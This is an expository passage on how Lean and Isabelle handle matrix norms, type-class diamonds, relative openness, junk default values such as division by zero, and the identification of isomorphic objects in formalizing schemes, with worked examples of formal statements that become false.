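| ℓ² operator norm | greatest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector | ≈ 1.62 |

Some basic facts hold for only some of these norms. Analysts constantly use ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖, which is true for the last three but false for the entrywise supremum. If every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix A is 1, then every entry of A² is 2, so ‖A²‖ = 2 while ‖A‖·‖A‖ = 1.

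If a user writes ‖A‖ for a matrix A without choosing a norm, the search for one fails and Lean reports an error. The user can then activate a norm for part of the file, for instance with the line `open scoped Matrix.Norms.L2Operator`. Lean therefore makes the user choose a norm for matrices, which it doesn't do for `ℝ × ℝ`. But the choice may appear hundreds of lines above the theorem, so a reader who sees only the theorem can't tell which norm it uses.

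Matrices have a default topology. All norms on matrices of a given size have the same open sets, so whether a sequence of matrices converges doesn't depend on which norm is used. Mathlib's *Analytic properties of the star* ensures that the ℓ² operator norm induces this default topology. It seems like a good general rule to provide a default only where the natural choices agree. Under that rule, `ℝ × ℝ` would have a default topology but no default distance, and every file that measures distances between pairs would need an extra line.

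Kudryashov (2026), in *norms on matrices*, suggested changing the arrangement for matrices so that they have one canonical norm, with the others as additional functions that a theorem can name. Kevin Buzzard remarked that a matrix is a function of row and column, and functions of this kind already have a norm. Wieser replied that type class search can't find that norm, because `Matrix` is a separate name and the search stops there. Sébastien Gouëzel doubted that the proposed change made sense, since Lean users can already compare norms using copies of the type.

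### Two routes to the same structure

Type class search can often reach the same structure in two ways. To interpret "open" in `ℝ × ℝ`, Lean can form the product of the topologies on each ℝ, or it can use the topology induced by the maximum metric. Lean users call this a diamond, after the shape of the diagram.

The two topologies have the same open sets, but that isn't enough for Lean to apply a lemma about one to the other. Lean compares the structure in the lemma with the structure in the goal by unfolding their definitions. If the definitions don't unfold to the same thing, the lemma doesn't apply, even if a separate theorem proves that the structures are equal. The user then gets a mismatch error for two expressions that look identical.

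Mathlib addresses this by storing the topology inside the metric structure, together with a proof that the metric induces it. Recovering the topology then only requires discarding the rest of the structure, which Baanen calls forgetful inheritance. For the Lᵖ distances, Mathlib first builds a temporary metric, proves that it induces the usual product structure, and then builds the permanent metric with the product structure inserted.

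In *Diamond with `EuclideanSpace` (`PiLp`)*, Hyun (2025) wanted to split the coordinates of a Euclidean space into two groups and show that a function remains integrable. Lean found no measure on the resulting type of pairs, so Hyun added an instance that copies the measure from the plain type to its Euclidean copy. But Mathlib already derives a measure from the inner product, and the two definitions of volume didn't match, which created a diamond. Gouëzel thought the new instance was the mistake, because a natural measure should scale with the distance, so changing the distance should also change the measure. Mathlib now copies only the information about which sets are measurable, not their sizes (Mathlib, *Measurable space structure on WithLp*).

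Diamonds mostly cost time, because the proof fails and someone has to find out why. They are more serious in the statement of a theorem. Suppose a formalizer wants a metric space X and, to be thorough, lists a topology as well:

```
[TopologicalSpace X] [MetricSpace X]
```

Adding `[TopologicalSpace X]` when X already has a metric gives X a second, unrelated topology. Lean can then interpret "compact" using the unrelated topology and "bounded" using the metric, which makes "every compact set is bounded" false. For example, let X be the real line with its usual metric, and let the only open sets in the second topology be the empty set and X. Every subset is then compact, including the whole line, which is unbounded. The correct version leaves out `[TopologicalSpace X]` because the metric already induces a topology. In Isabelle, a type constructor can belong to a class in only one way, so competing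 metrics on the same type can't arise through type classes.

### Open in what?

The interval [0, 1/2), which includes 0 but not 1/2, is open in [0, 1] but not in the real line. Within [0, 1], it is exactly the set of points at distance less than 1/2 from 0. In the real line, every interval around 0 also contains negative numbers. In Lean, "open in ℝ" and "open in [0, 1]" are claims about sets of different types:

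```
IsOpen (Set.Ico (0:ℝ) (1/2))                   -- false: open in ℝ
IsOpen {x : Set.Icc (0:ℝ) 1 | (x:ℝ) < 1/2}     -- true: open in [0, 1]
```

In the second line, Lean treats the closed interval `Set.Icc 0 1` as a type whose elements are real numbers bundled with a proof that they lie between 0 and 1. The search finds a metric for this type too, which Mathlib's rule for subsets defines as the distance in ℝ. Isabelle keeps the elements as ordinary real numbers and names the ambient set instead. There, `open {0..<1/2::real}` is false, while `openin (top_of_set {0..1}) {0..<1/2::real}` is true.

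If the formal text drops the ambient space, the effect depends on whether "open" appears in the conclusion or in a hypothesis. Let f be a continuous function on [0, 1]. The set where f is positive is open in [0, 1] but not always in ℝ, since for f = 1 it is all of [0, 1]. Stating the conclusion for ℝ would therefore block the proof. If "U is open" is a hypothesis, reading it relative to ℝ excludes every subset of [0, 1] that contains an endpoint. The theorem then covers fewer cases than the author's, and the original proof may well work unchanged.

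For continuity and derivatives, both systems usually take a function on the whole type and add the subset S as a further argument.

| Claim | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| f is continuous on S | `ContinuousOn f S` | `continuous_on S f` |
| f has derivative f′ at x within S | `HasFDerivWithinAt f f' S x` | `(f has_derivative f') (at x within S)` |

In the second row, f′ is a linear map, the best linear approximation to f near x. Only the values of f on S count. The step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise is therefore continuous on [0, 1], where it is constantly 1. A formalizer who instead writes that f is continuous *at every point of* [0, 1] states a stronger condition, which the step function fails because it jumps at 0 when the negative numbers count. Using this condition as a hypothesis in the intermediate value theorem would needlessly exclude the step function.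 Similarly, |x| has derivative 1 at 0 within [0, 1] but no derivative at 0 in the real line.

A derivative relative to a set S may also fail to be unique. If S contains only the point 0, every number is a derivative of every function at 0 within S, because there are no other points to compare with. If S is a horizontal line in the plane, the derivative in the vertical direction can be anything. Authors who write "the derivative of f on S" assume that S is open, or at least has enough points in every direction, but they may not say so.

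Mathlib also treats the interval [x, y] as a space in its own right, a manifold with boundary (roughly, a space that looks like a piece of Euclidean space near each point, with an edge). This requires x < y, since otherwise the interval is empty or a single point. A paper would hardly mention the condition. Type class search is not designed to prove inequalities, so, according to Baanen, the user supplies x < y in a wrapper called `Fact`, which the search can find among the assumptions.

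### Types, locales and carrier sets in Isabelle

Much of HOL-Analysis, Isabelle's main analysis library, uses type classes. A theorem about metric spaces is stated for a type in the class `metric_space`, without listing the distance as an assumption. This keeps statements short, but each type can have only one metric. Isabelle's classes can also take only one type parameter. A vector space involves two types, the vectors and the scalars, so the class-based library fixes the scalars as the real numbers, as Baanen explains. Lean's classes can take several parameters, and Mathlib's general notion of a vector space takes the scalars as one of them.

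Isabelle's more explicit alternative is a locale, a named context with variables and assumptions about them. The locale for metric spaces in HOL-Analysis has a carrier set M and a function d, with the assumption that d is a distance on M. To apply a theorem from this locale, the user has to specify M and d and prove that d is a distance on M. The maximum metric and the Euclidean metric on pairs of reals can then appear in the same theorem as two different functions. M can also be any subset of a type, so a theorem about metric spaces applies directly to [0, 1]. But a theorem inside a locale doesn't repeat the assumptions, so the reader has to look them up in the context.

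A smooth manifold has a tangent space at each point p, which is the vector space of directions in which one can leave p. In Lean, the tangent space can be a type that depends on p. Types in Isabelle/HOL cannot depend on values, so the tangent spaces have to be carrier sets inside one larger type. Most of the library's theorems on linear algebra were about vector spaces that fill an entire type, so they did not apply to these tangent spaces.

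Immler and Zhan (2018), in *Smooth Manifolds*, solved this with a method called types-to-sets, which turns a theorem about all types with suitable operations into a theorem about carrier sets. The method first replaces the operations that come from the type class with explicit variables. Then, given a nonempty set S, it temporarily assumes a type whose elements correspond one to one with those of S and applies the theorem to this type. Finally, it translates the result back, so that "for all x" becomes "for all x in S", and removes the assumption about the temporary type. The user gets the theorem for S without proving it again, but has to show that S is closed under the operations and satisfies the axioms.

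Immler and Zhan combine the two styles. The topology of the manifold comes from a type class, so the user doesn't name it. A chart maps part of the manifold to Euclidean space and comes with its two open sets. Smoothness always refers to an explicit set. For example, `k-smooth_on S f` means that f is k times continuously differentiable on S. *A Construction of the Lie Algebra of a Lie Group in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) builds on this work and also generally uses sets instead of types, because part of a manifold often has to be treated as a manifold.

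Macbeth (2021), in *An example of a manifold*, describes the preparations for proving in Lean that the sphere is a smooth manifold. One step concerned Mathlib's orthogonal projection, which sends each vector of a space E to the nearest vector in a subspace K. The projection had produced elements of E, and Macbeth changed it to produce elements of K, treated as a type. The assumption that K is complete had been a statement about a subset of E and became one that type class search can find.

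Fixed types can also make a proof harder. The natural way to compute the volume of an n-dimensional ball is by induction on n, but Eberl notes that this is very difficult in Isabelle because the type would change at every step. Eberl's proof therefore represents points as functions on a finite set of coordinates and adds one coordinate at a time. No type supplies the metric in this representation, so the lemma states the Euclidean condition in full, that the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates is at most r.

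## What does a formal expression mean outside its domain?

In Lean and Isabelle, a function from the real numbers to the real numbers is total, meaning that it has a value at every real number. Many functions in ordinary mathematics are partial. For example, 1/x has no value at 0, and many functions have no derivative at some points. A formal library has to fill these gaps with default values, such as Lean's 1/0 = 0. They are also called junk values because, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains, nobody should ever have to know what they are.

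Authors rarely write "where b is not zero" next to a fraction a/b, since the fraction would make no sense otherwise. If a formalizer leaves the condition out too, Lean reports no error. The theorem then also covers the case b = 0, where Lean defines a/b to be 0.

### The main default values

Mathlib gives these values to expressions that mathematicians usually leave undefined:

| Expression | In Lean | Value |
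|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | `x / 0`, `0⁻¹` | 0 |
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | `Nat.sub` | 0 |
| Square root of a negative number | `Real.sqrt` | 0 |
| Logarithm of 0 | `Real.log` | 0 |
| Logarithm of a negative number x | `Real.log` | logarithm of −x |
| Derivative where none exists | `deriv` | 0 |
| Integral of a non-integrable function | `MeasureTheory.integral` | 0 |
| Sum of a divergent series | `tsum` | 0 |
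| Dimension of an infinite-dimensional space | `Module.finrank` | 0 |
| Least element of an empty set of natural numbers | `sInf` | 0 |

These values are easy to misremember. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in Lean datasets, warns about several of them but gives two incorrectly. It lists `Real.log x` as 0 for every negative x, but in Mathlib `Real.log (-x)` equals `Real.log x` (`Real.log_neg_eq_log`). It also lists `Real.arcsin x` as 0 for every x outside [−1, 1], but `Real.arcsin 2` is π/2 (`Real.arcsin_of_one_le`).

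Some integrals from a calculus course also get the default value. For example, the integral of sin x / x from 1 to infinity is about 0.62 by the Riemann definition but doesn't exist by the Lebesgue definition. Lean uses the Lebesgue definition and assigns 0 in such cases, as *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns. The false claim that this integral is less than 1/2 therefore has a valid Lean proof. Infinite sums behave the same way. The series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … converges to π/4, but `tsum` gives 0 because the series diverges when all its terms are made positive. Mathlib instead states the formula as a limit of partial sums, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) mention in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

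Isabelle agrees with Lean on division by zero and on subtraction of natural numbers, but its square root of −4 is −2. It fixes no particular value for limits, derivatives and infinite sums that do not exist. Paulson (2021) describes the method in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* The library first defines a relation, such as "the sequence converges to a", and then defines the limit as the number a for which this holds. If there is no such number, the limit is an arbitrary number, and Isabelle can prove very little about it. It can prove that the number equals itself, and that any other description that no number of the same type satisfies yields the same number.

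### A false theorem about constant functions

Calculus courses teach that if the derivative of f is zero everywhere, then f is constant. A direct translation into Lean would be:

```
theorem const_of_deriv_zero (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x, deriv f x = 0) : ∀ x y, f x = f y
```

This is false. Let f be the step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. It is constant near any point other than 0, so its derivative there is 0. At 0 it has no derivative, because the slope of f between a negative number t and 0 is 1/|t|, which grows without bound as t approaches 0. Lean therefore sets `deriv f 0` to the default value 0. The hypothesis `h` holds at every x, but f(−1) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

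The informal theorem presupposes that f has a derivative everywhere. The corrected version includes this as a hypothesis:

```
theorem const_of_deriv_zero (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : Differentiable ℝ f)
    (h : ∀ x, deriv f x = 0) : ∀ x y, f x = f y
```

Mathlib has the same hypothesis in `is_const_of_fderiv_eq_zero`, which also covers functions of several variables.

The step function jumps, but a continuous function can also have `deriv` equal to 0 everywhere without being constant. An example is the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 but is constant on infinitely many intervals whose lengths add up to 1, so its derivative is 0 inside them. At every other point between 0 and 1 it has no derivative, so `deriv` is 0 there too.

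Another way to correct the theorem is to avoid `deriv` and write the hypothesis as `∀ x, HasDerivAt f 0 x`, which means that f has derivative 0 at every x. `HasDerivAt` is a relation, so it has no default value, and it is false at the jump.

In Isabelle, the uncorrected theorem is neither provable nor refutable. Isabelle defines `deriv f x` as "some number that is a derivative of f at x", which at the jump is the arbitrary number described above, and its axioms don't determine whether that number is 0. If it is 0, the step function is a counterexample. If it isn't, any function whose `deriv` is 0 everywhere must be differentiable everywhere, so the theorem is true.

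### What a forgotten condition does to a theorem

The zero-derivative theorem became false without its domain condition. The same happens to "n − 1 < n" for natural numbers, which fails at n = 0 because 0 − 1 is 0. People usually notice such errors when they try to prove the statement. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a paper on ByteDance's prover, also includes a prompt for finding them. The prompt lists default values and asks a model whether a statement that holds in ordinary mathematics fails only because of one of them.

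A forgotten condition can also make a theorem vacuously true. Suppose a theorem about natural numbers a and b assumes that a − b < 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the assumption is never satisfied and the theorem is vacuous, like `primes_are_odd`.

Sometimes a theorem is empty for only some of the cases it should cover. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, describe AutoIP, a Lean library that AI agents wrote from a text by the authors. One lemma concerns two subspaces U and V of a Hilbert space, where U is finite-dimensional and has a smaller dimension than V. It concludes that V contains a nonzero vector orthogonal to all of U. The first formal version wrote the condition as

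```
Module.finrank 𝕜 U < Module.finrank 𝕜 V
```

If V is infinite-dimensional, the right-hand side is 0 and the condition fails, so the formal lemma doesn't apply to any infinite-dimensional V, although the informal one does. AutoIP's tests would not have caught this problem, because they require an example that satisfies the hypotheses, and any suitable finite-dimensional V provides one. The corrected lemma uses `Module.rank`, which is an infinite cardinal for infinite-dimensional spaces.

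The same default value can instead make a theorem too broad. If a theorem uses `finrank` to assume that the dimension of V is *at most* 3, infinite-dimensional spaces satisfy the assumption because their `finrank` is 0. The theorem then covers spaces its author meant to exclude, and may be false for them.

Other theorems remain true without the condition, which makes them stronger. Textbooks state (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c for nonzero c. In Lean it also holds for c = 0, where it becomes 0 = 0 + 0. Mathlib's substitution rule for integrals doesn't require the function to be integrable. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, found this rule hard to interpret, since one integral might be 0 because it doesn't exist while the other exists and equals 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the lemma next to it in Mathlib proves that the integrand on one side is integrable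 exactly when the integrand on the other side is. Together the two results show that either both integrals exist and are equal or neither exists.

In *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion among users of the proof assistant Rocq, one participant argues that a theorem about total division proves more than the usual one because it includes a zero denominator. This is correct, but a mathematician usually learns nothing from the extra case. Someone who needs to know that an integral exists can't learn it from the substitution rule alone.

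### A default value nobody chose

Default values can also come from definitions that the statement doesn't show. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive integers n when the real part of s is greater than 1, and it extends to all complex numbers except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. When David Loeffler first announced a Lean version, the statement did not exclude s = 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that this might be a problem. If Lean's value for ζ(1) were 0, s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be trivially false.

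Nobody had chosen a value for ζ(1). Mathlib's definition, as Loeffler and Stoll explain, uses the formulas

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s),

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2).

Here Λ₀ is an integral that has a value for every s, and Γ is the gamma function. At s = 1 the last fraction in the first line is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. Since Γ(1/2) is the square root of π, the second line multiplies Λ(1) by 1, so Lean's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1. A long calculation shows that this equals (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

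So the announced statement was correct, but by luck. In the discussion Boldt started, Buzzard noted that Mathlib's version now has the condition s ≠ 1. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI could use such a corner case to prove or refute a conjecture's formal statement, and that mathematicians might then believe the conjecture itself was settled.

*A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) describes a definition that the usual convention would have made wrong. The relative entropy of two quantum states measures how well experiments can tell them apart. It is 0 if the states are identical and infinite for some pairs of different states. Mathlib's convention would suggest 0 as the default value in the infinite case. But the lemma uses the smallest relative entropy between a given state and a set of others, so one state at infinite relative entropy would have reduced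 the minimum to 0.

The team used the numbers from 0 to infinity instead. This made the algebra harder, because subtracting infinity from infinity has no sensible result. It also exposed a gap in the published proof, which subtracted two relative entropies without checking that they were finite. The team repaired the step using only sums.

### The case for total functions

Boldt also asked whether somebody could divide by zero deep inside a proof without Lean detecting it. Many false proofs that 1 = 0 do this by assuming a = b and later cancelling a factor of a − b. Bhavik Mehta answered that Lean would reject such a proof because the theorem about division that it relies on doesn't apply. The cancellation rule requires the factor to be nonzero. Lean lets anyone write a/b and puts the condition b ≠ 0 in the theorems that need it, an arrangement Buzzard had defended in a 2020 post, *Division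 by zero in type theory: a FAQ*.

A theorem whose statement doesn't involve division is therefore safe, even if its proof uses division. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Paulson compares Isabelle's division to a private definition that a mathematician might introduce to make a proof easier.

Total functions also save a lot of work. If every division required a proof that the denominator is not zero, then writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) would require separate proofs for 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5. Jireh Loreaux suggested that Boldt try writing this number with a Mathlib operation that only accepts invertible denominators.

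Replacing a term with an equal one would become harder too. Suppose x/y contains a proof that y ≠ 0, and the user wants to replace y with z because y = z. The old proof is still about y, so the new expression doesn't type-check until the user converts the proof. With total division, there is no proof to convert. Paulson also points out that laws such as (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd) hold without conditions, although x/x = 1 still requires x ≠ 0. The same reasoning led to the total `deriv`. *Differential Calculus*, a chapter from a Lean textbook, explains that having to prove differentiability every time one refers to a derivative would be inconvenient.

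These arguments seem convincing for proofs, which the kernel checks, but they are weaker for statements. Clason and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to know the default value of every function in a formal statement to read it correctly.

### Subtypes, optional values and partial logics

One alternative is to restrict the inputs. In the proof assistant PVS, the second argument of division can have the type of nonzero real numbers. Writing a fraction then creates an obligation to prove that its denominator is nonzero, even if the fraction appears only in a theorem's statement. Dominic Mulligan noted in the 2015 discussion *Adventures in Formalization 4* that division in Agda takes a proof that the denominator is nonzero, which Agda tries to find automatically.

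With this approach nobody can forget the condition, but moving between a type and its subtypes takes effort. Loeffler and Stoll first indexed their series by the type of positive natural numbers. They found converting to and from ordinary natural numbers too cumbersome, so they now index by all natural numbers and ignore the term at 0.

A function can also return an optional value, which is either a number or `none`. The EML project used this in its formalization of Odrzywołek's *All elementary functions from a single binary operator* (2026). Odrzywołek showed that the operation

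eml(x, y) = exp(x) − log(y)

and the constant 1 are enough to build every function on a scientific calculator. Some of the formulas rely on log 0 being minus infinity, so a direct translation into Lean fails, because Mathlib's log 0 is 0. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes the project's solution: its evaluation function for real numbers returns `none` as soon as a logarithm receives an argument that isn't positive.

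The square root shows a drawback of this approach. For positive x, √x equals exp(½ log x). At x = 0, Mathlib's default values make this formula exp(0) = 1 instead of 0, while the project's evaluation gives `none`. No other single formula works for all x ≥ 0, because any formula that has a value at 0 under the project's rules is smooth there, but √x becomes infinitely steep at 0. The project therefore changed the order of the quantifiers and proved that for every x ≥ 0 there is a formula whose value is √x, using exp(½ log x) for positive x and the constant 0 for x = 0. This is weaker than having one formula for all x, because it allows a different formula for each x.

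Optional values can also produce strange equations. If 1/0 and 2/0 are both `none`, then 1/0 = 2/0 is true. James Hanson's collection *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* includes a proof that 2 − 3 equals infinity under Mathlib's optional subtraction. The proof works because Mathlib also uses `none` to represent infinity when it extends the natural numbers to include it.

A more radical alternative is to change the logic. IMPS, a proof assistant that William Farmer and colleagues built in the 1990s, allows terms that have no value and treats any equation containing one as false. The zero-derivative theorem is then correct as first written. The step function has no derivative at its jump, so "f′(0) = 0" is false and the function doesn't satisfy the hypothesis.

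But a similar problem arises with "not equal". Consider the theorem that if f′(x) ≠ 0 for every x, then f never takes the same value twice. This is true if f has a derivative everywhere. The function |x| has derivative −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0, where it has none. In a logic like that of IMPS, "f′(0) = 0" is false, so "f′(0) ≠ 0" is true and |x| satisfies the hypothesis. But |−1| = |1|, so the theorem is false in such a logic unless it also assumes that f is differentiable. Lean doesn't need that assumption here, because `deriv f x` can only be nonzero if the derivative exists, though it does need it to prove that a function with f′(x) = 0 everywhere is constant.

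Paulson objects instead that users of these logics must constantly deal with whether a term is defined, which is seldom an issue in practice. They also lose the rule that x = x, which fails for undefined terms. Paulson reports that such logics haven't caught on.

Most of the extra work these alternatives require falls on whoever writes the proofs, and AI agents now write many of them. Clason and colleagues therefore aim to define each new function in AutoIP only where it makes sense. For example, the Moore–Penrose inverse of an operator T takes y to the smallest x that solves Tx = y as nearly as possible, but such an x exists only for some y. The agents' first version returned 0 for all other y, but the current version is a linear map that has no value there. The change took several hours of agent compute and made the library's proofs longer, though Clason and colleagues think the added length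 matters little. Because AutoIP builds on Mathlib, its statements still need hypotheses that exclude Mathlib's default values.

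## Why is it hard for a checker to treat isomorphic objects as the same?

In Lean, the natural number 3 and the real number 3 are different objects. The natural number comes from adding 1 to 0 three times, while the real number is, in Mathlib, a class of sequences of rational numbers. Mathematicians can write "let n be a natural number with n ≤ x" for a real number x without comment. Lean can't compare numbers of different types, so the elaborator inserts a coercion, a function that turns each natural number into the corresponding real number. The user doesn't type the coercion, but Lean displays it as an arrow, as in ↑n ≤ x.

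It makes no difference whether Lean converts two natural numbers before or after adding them. For subtraction the order matters, because Lean's value for 2 − 3 in the natural numbers is 0:

```
((2 - 3 : ℕ) : ℝ)                -- 0: subtract, then convert
((2 : ℕ) : ℝ) - ((3 : ℕ) : ℝ)    -- -1: convert, then subtract
```

On paper both are "2 − 3".

The natural numbers and their copies among the real numbers are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one correspondence between them preserves their structure, here addition and multiplication. Mathematicians often write "=" between isomorphic objects. Buzzard (2024), in *Grothendieck's use of equality*, gives the example ℝ² × ℝ = ℝ³. Hardly anyone would question this equation, although an element of the left side is a pair ((a, b), c) whose first entry is itself a pair, and an element of the right side is a triple (a, b, c).

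In a proof assistant, if A = B, then anything true of A is also true of B. An isomorphism doesn't guarantee this, because some statements depend on how an object was built. For example, "the first entry of every element is a pair" is true of ℝ² × ℝ but not of ℝ³. Mathematicians avoid such statements by habit, but a checker's rules don't exclude them, so someone has to prove that each statement carries over.

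### Inverting 2 and then 3

Buzzard's main example comes from algebra. A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the integers ℤ. (All rings here are commutative, so ab = ba.) Adding an inverse of an element f to a ring R gives the ring R[1/f], called a localization of R. For example, ℤ[1/2] consists of the fractions whose denominator is a power of 2.

Inverting f and then g in a ring R gives R[1/f][1/g], and inverting the product in one step gives R[1/fg]. Mathematicians write that these rings are equal. If R is the ring of integers, f = 2 and g = 3, both rings consist of the fractions whose denominator has no prime factors other than 2 and 3.

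The usual construction represents a fraction by all the pairs (numerator, denominator) that stand for it. In ℤ[1/6], the denominators are powers of 6, and 1/6 is the set

{(1, 6), (6, 36), (36, 216), …}.

In ℤ[1/2][1/3], the numerators are elements of ℤ[1/2] and the denominators are powers of 3. There 1/6 is the set

{(1/2, 3), (3/2, 9), (9/2, 27), …},

where 1/2 is itself the set {(1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8), …}. The two versions of 1/6 have no element in common.

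The isomorphism sends r/6ᵏ to (r/2ᵏ)/3ᵏ. It is the only one, because it has to send each integer to itself and 6 has only one inverse. No reader could pick the wrong isomorphism, so the "=" does no harm on paper.

### Three formalizations of schemes in Lean

Schemes, which Alexander Grothendieck introduced around 1960, are the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. The simplest ones, affine schemes, are spaces built from rings. For ℤ, the points of the space are the primes 2, 3, 5, … and one extra point. Each integer acts as a function that vanishes at the primes dividing it. Every open set has its own ring of functions, and on the set where 6 doesn't vanish, this ring is ℤ[1/6].

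In *Schemes in Lean*, Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues (2021) describe formalizing schemes three times. The first version, from 2017 and 2018, soon ran into the equality problem. The integers 6 and 12 vanish at the same points, so the textbook definition assigns both ℤ[1/6] and ℤ[1/12] to one open set. Grothendieck calls such rings equal, but a formal definition has to specify one ring. Reid Barton suggested inverting every element that vanishes nowhere on the open set, here every integer ±2ᵃ3ᵇ, so that the ring depends only on the open set.

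Computer scientists in the Lean community were skeptical of an untested definition, so the team set out to prove that an affine scheme is a scheme. The proof required a lemma about gluing functions. In the simplest case, if a fraction can be written with a power of 2 as its denominator and also with a power of 3, it is an integer. Chris Hughes, then a first-year undergraduate, had proved the general lemma for the rings R[1/f].

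The proof also needed the lemma on smaller open sets. For example, the set where 5 doesn't vanish has the ring ℤ[1/5]. For this ring, Hughes's lemma is about ℤ[1/5][1/2] and ℤ[1/5][1/3], but the team needed the same fact about ℤ[1/10] and ℤ[1/15]. The Stacks Project, the online reference they were following, applies the lemma in one line, but this step took several hundred lines in Lean.

Most of that work went into checking maps. The lemma involves maps between the rings, so besides showing that corresponding rings are isomorphic, someone has to prove that applying a map and then the isomorphism gives the same result as applying the isomorphism and then the corresponding map. Buzzard found these proofs tedious and without mathematical content, and none of them were useful anywhere else.

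### Describing an object by its properties

The second version solved the problem by changing the lemma. Hughes had proved it for *the* localization, meaning one particular construction. The team now proved it for *a* localization, meaning any ring with the right properties. Neil Strickland proposed three conditions for a ring T, with a map from R to T, to be a localization of R at a set S of elements to be inverted (S contains 1 and all products of its elements):

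1. Every element of S has an inverse in T.
2. Every element of T is a fraction r/s, with r from R and s from S.
3. An element r of R becomes 0 in T exactly when rs = 0 for some s in S.

ℤ[1/2][1/3] is a localization of ℤ at the powers of 6. Both 2 and 3 have inverses in it, so 6 does too. Every element can be written as a/(2ᵐ3ⁿ), which equals a·3ᵐ2ⁿ/6ᵐ⁺ⁿ, the form required by condition 2. The only integer that maps to 0 is 0 itself. A theorem about any localization at the powers of 6 therefore applies to ℤ[1/2][1/3] directly, without being transferred along an isomorphism.

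Textbooks usually characterize localizations by a universal property, which describes the maps from T to every other ring in which the elements of S have inverses. This property is equivalent to Strickland's conditions but harder to use. Deriving condition 3 from it requires a suitable choice of the other ring, and the standard choice is the explicit construction that the property was supposed to make unnecessary. Buzzard therefore rejects the common view that one can develop the theory from the universal property alone.

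Buzzard and colleagues expected that proving the more general lemma would be hard. But the original proof had used only the three facts in Strickland's list, so it still worked, and the change removed hundreds of lines. In Mathlib today, a theorem about localizations can begin like this:

```
variable {R T : Type*} [CommRing R] [CommRing T] [Algebra R T]
  (f : R) [IsLocalization.Away f T]
```

Here T is any ring with the properties of R[1/f]. The third version of schemes, which went into Mathlib, also changed the definition of the functions on an open set. The new definition follows Robin Hartshorne's textbook, where a function assigns a fraction to each point and must be given by a single fraction near each point. With this definition, gluing is straightforward and doesn't need Hughes's lemma.

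### Schemes in Isabelle

Buzzard publicly doubted that Isabelle could handle schemes. A scheme has a ring for each open set U, and in Lean this ring is a type that depends on U, which Isabelle/HOL doesn't allow. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) nevertheless formalized schemes in Isabelle/HOL in 7,300 lines and proved the same test theorem, that an affine scheme is a scheme.

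They used locales and made the rings carrier sets inside one larger type, as with the tangent spaces of a manifold. A function assigns a ring to each open set, and addition, multiplication, 0 and 1 are also functions of the open set. This makes statements long. Saying that something is a map between two such families of rings (presheaves) on the same space requires 17 arguments.

The logic also affects the definition of a scheme. On paper, each point of a scheme has a neighborhood that comes from "some commutative ring". Isabelle/HOL can't quantify over all types inside a definition, so the formal version has an extra argument that fixes the type of that ring's elements. In another formal definition, a reviewer found an easily corrected inaccuracy after Isabelle had accepted the file.

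Bordg and colleagues never had to identify R[1/f][1/g] with R[1/fg] because they followed Hartshorne from the start, so the difficulty in Lean came more from the choice of textbook than from the logic. Isabelle would not have made the equation easier. The elements of the two rings have different types in their Isabelle construction, so the equation isn't well formed there, whereas in Lean it is well formed but unprovable.

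Another of the Lean team's problems does come from dependent types. Let ι be the map that sends every point of a space to itself, so that ι(U) = U for every open set U. This equation is a theorem in Lean, but it doesn't hold by definition. Lean therefore treats the ring of functions on ι(U) and the ring of functions on U as different types, and replacing one with the other caused errors. Barton solved this by restricting functions from ι(U) to U, which requires only that U is contained in ι(U). In Isabelle, both rings are subsets of the same type, and ordinary substitution works.

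### "Canonical" maps and hidden signs

Texts often justify an identification by calling the isomorphism canonical. The word appears hundreds of times in the first volume of Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry, without a definition. This does no harm for localizations, since only one isomorphism is possible, but in other cases there are several.

The powers of 2, including 1/2, 1/4 and so on, form a group under multiplication that is isomorphic to the integers under addition. One isomorphism matches n with 2ⁿ and another matches n with 2⁻ⁿ. Most people would choose the first, but nothing in the two groups favors it. Similarly, following any isomorphism between commutative groups by inversion gives another isomorphism, which is different from the first unless every element is its own inverse.

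Research mathematics has the same ambiguity. A central theorem of class field theory, a branch of number theory, gives a "canonical" isomorphism between two commutative groups. Buzzard points out that mathematicians use two versions, each the inverse of the other in the sense just described. Those who study Shimura varieties prefer one and those who study Heegner points prefer the other, in both cases because it leads to fewer minus signs.

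Group cohomology has a similar choice. At one step, some authors combine an element b and a symmetry g into the difference b − gb, and others use gb − b. A proof that combines results from two books with different conventions can end up with the wrong sign.

If a translator writes only that an isomorphism *exists*, the formal statement is true under either convention but too weak for most uses. For example, by the first isomorphism theorem, if φ is a homomorphism from a group G to another group, then G/ker φ is isomorphic to the image of φ. Here G/ker φ is G with any two elements merged if φ sends them to the same place. Anyone who applies the theorem usually needs the formula for the isomorphism, which sends the class of g to φ(g). Mathlib therefore includes the result as a definition of this isomorphism rather than as a theorem that one exists.

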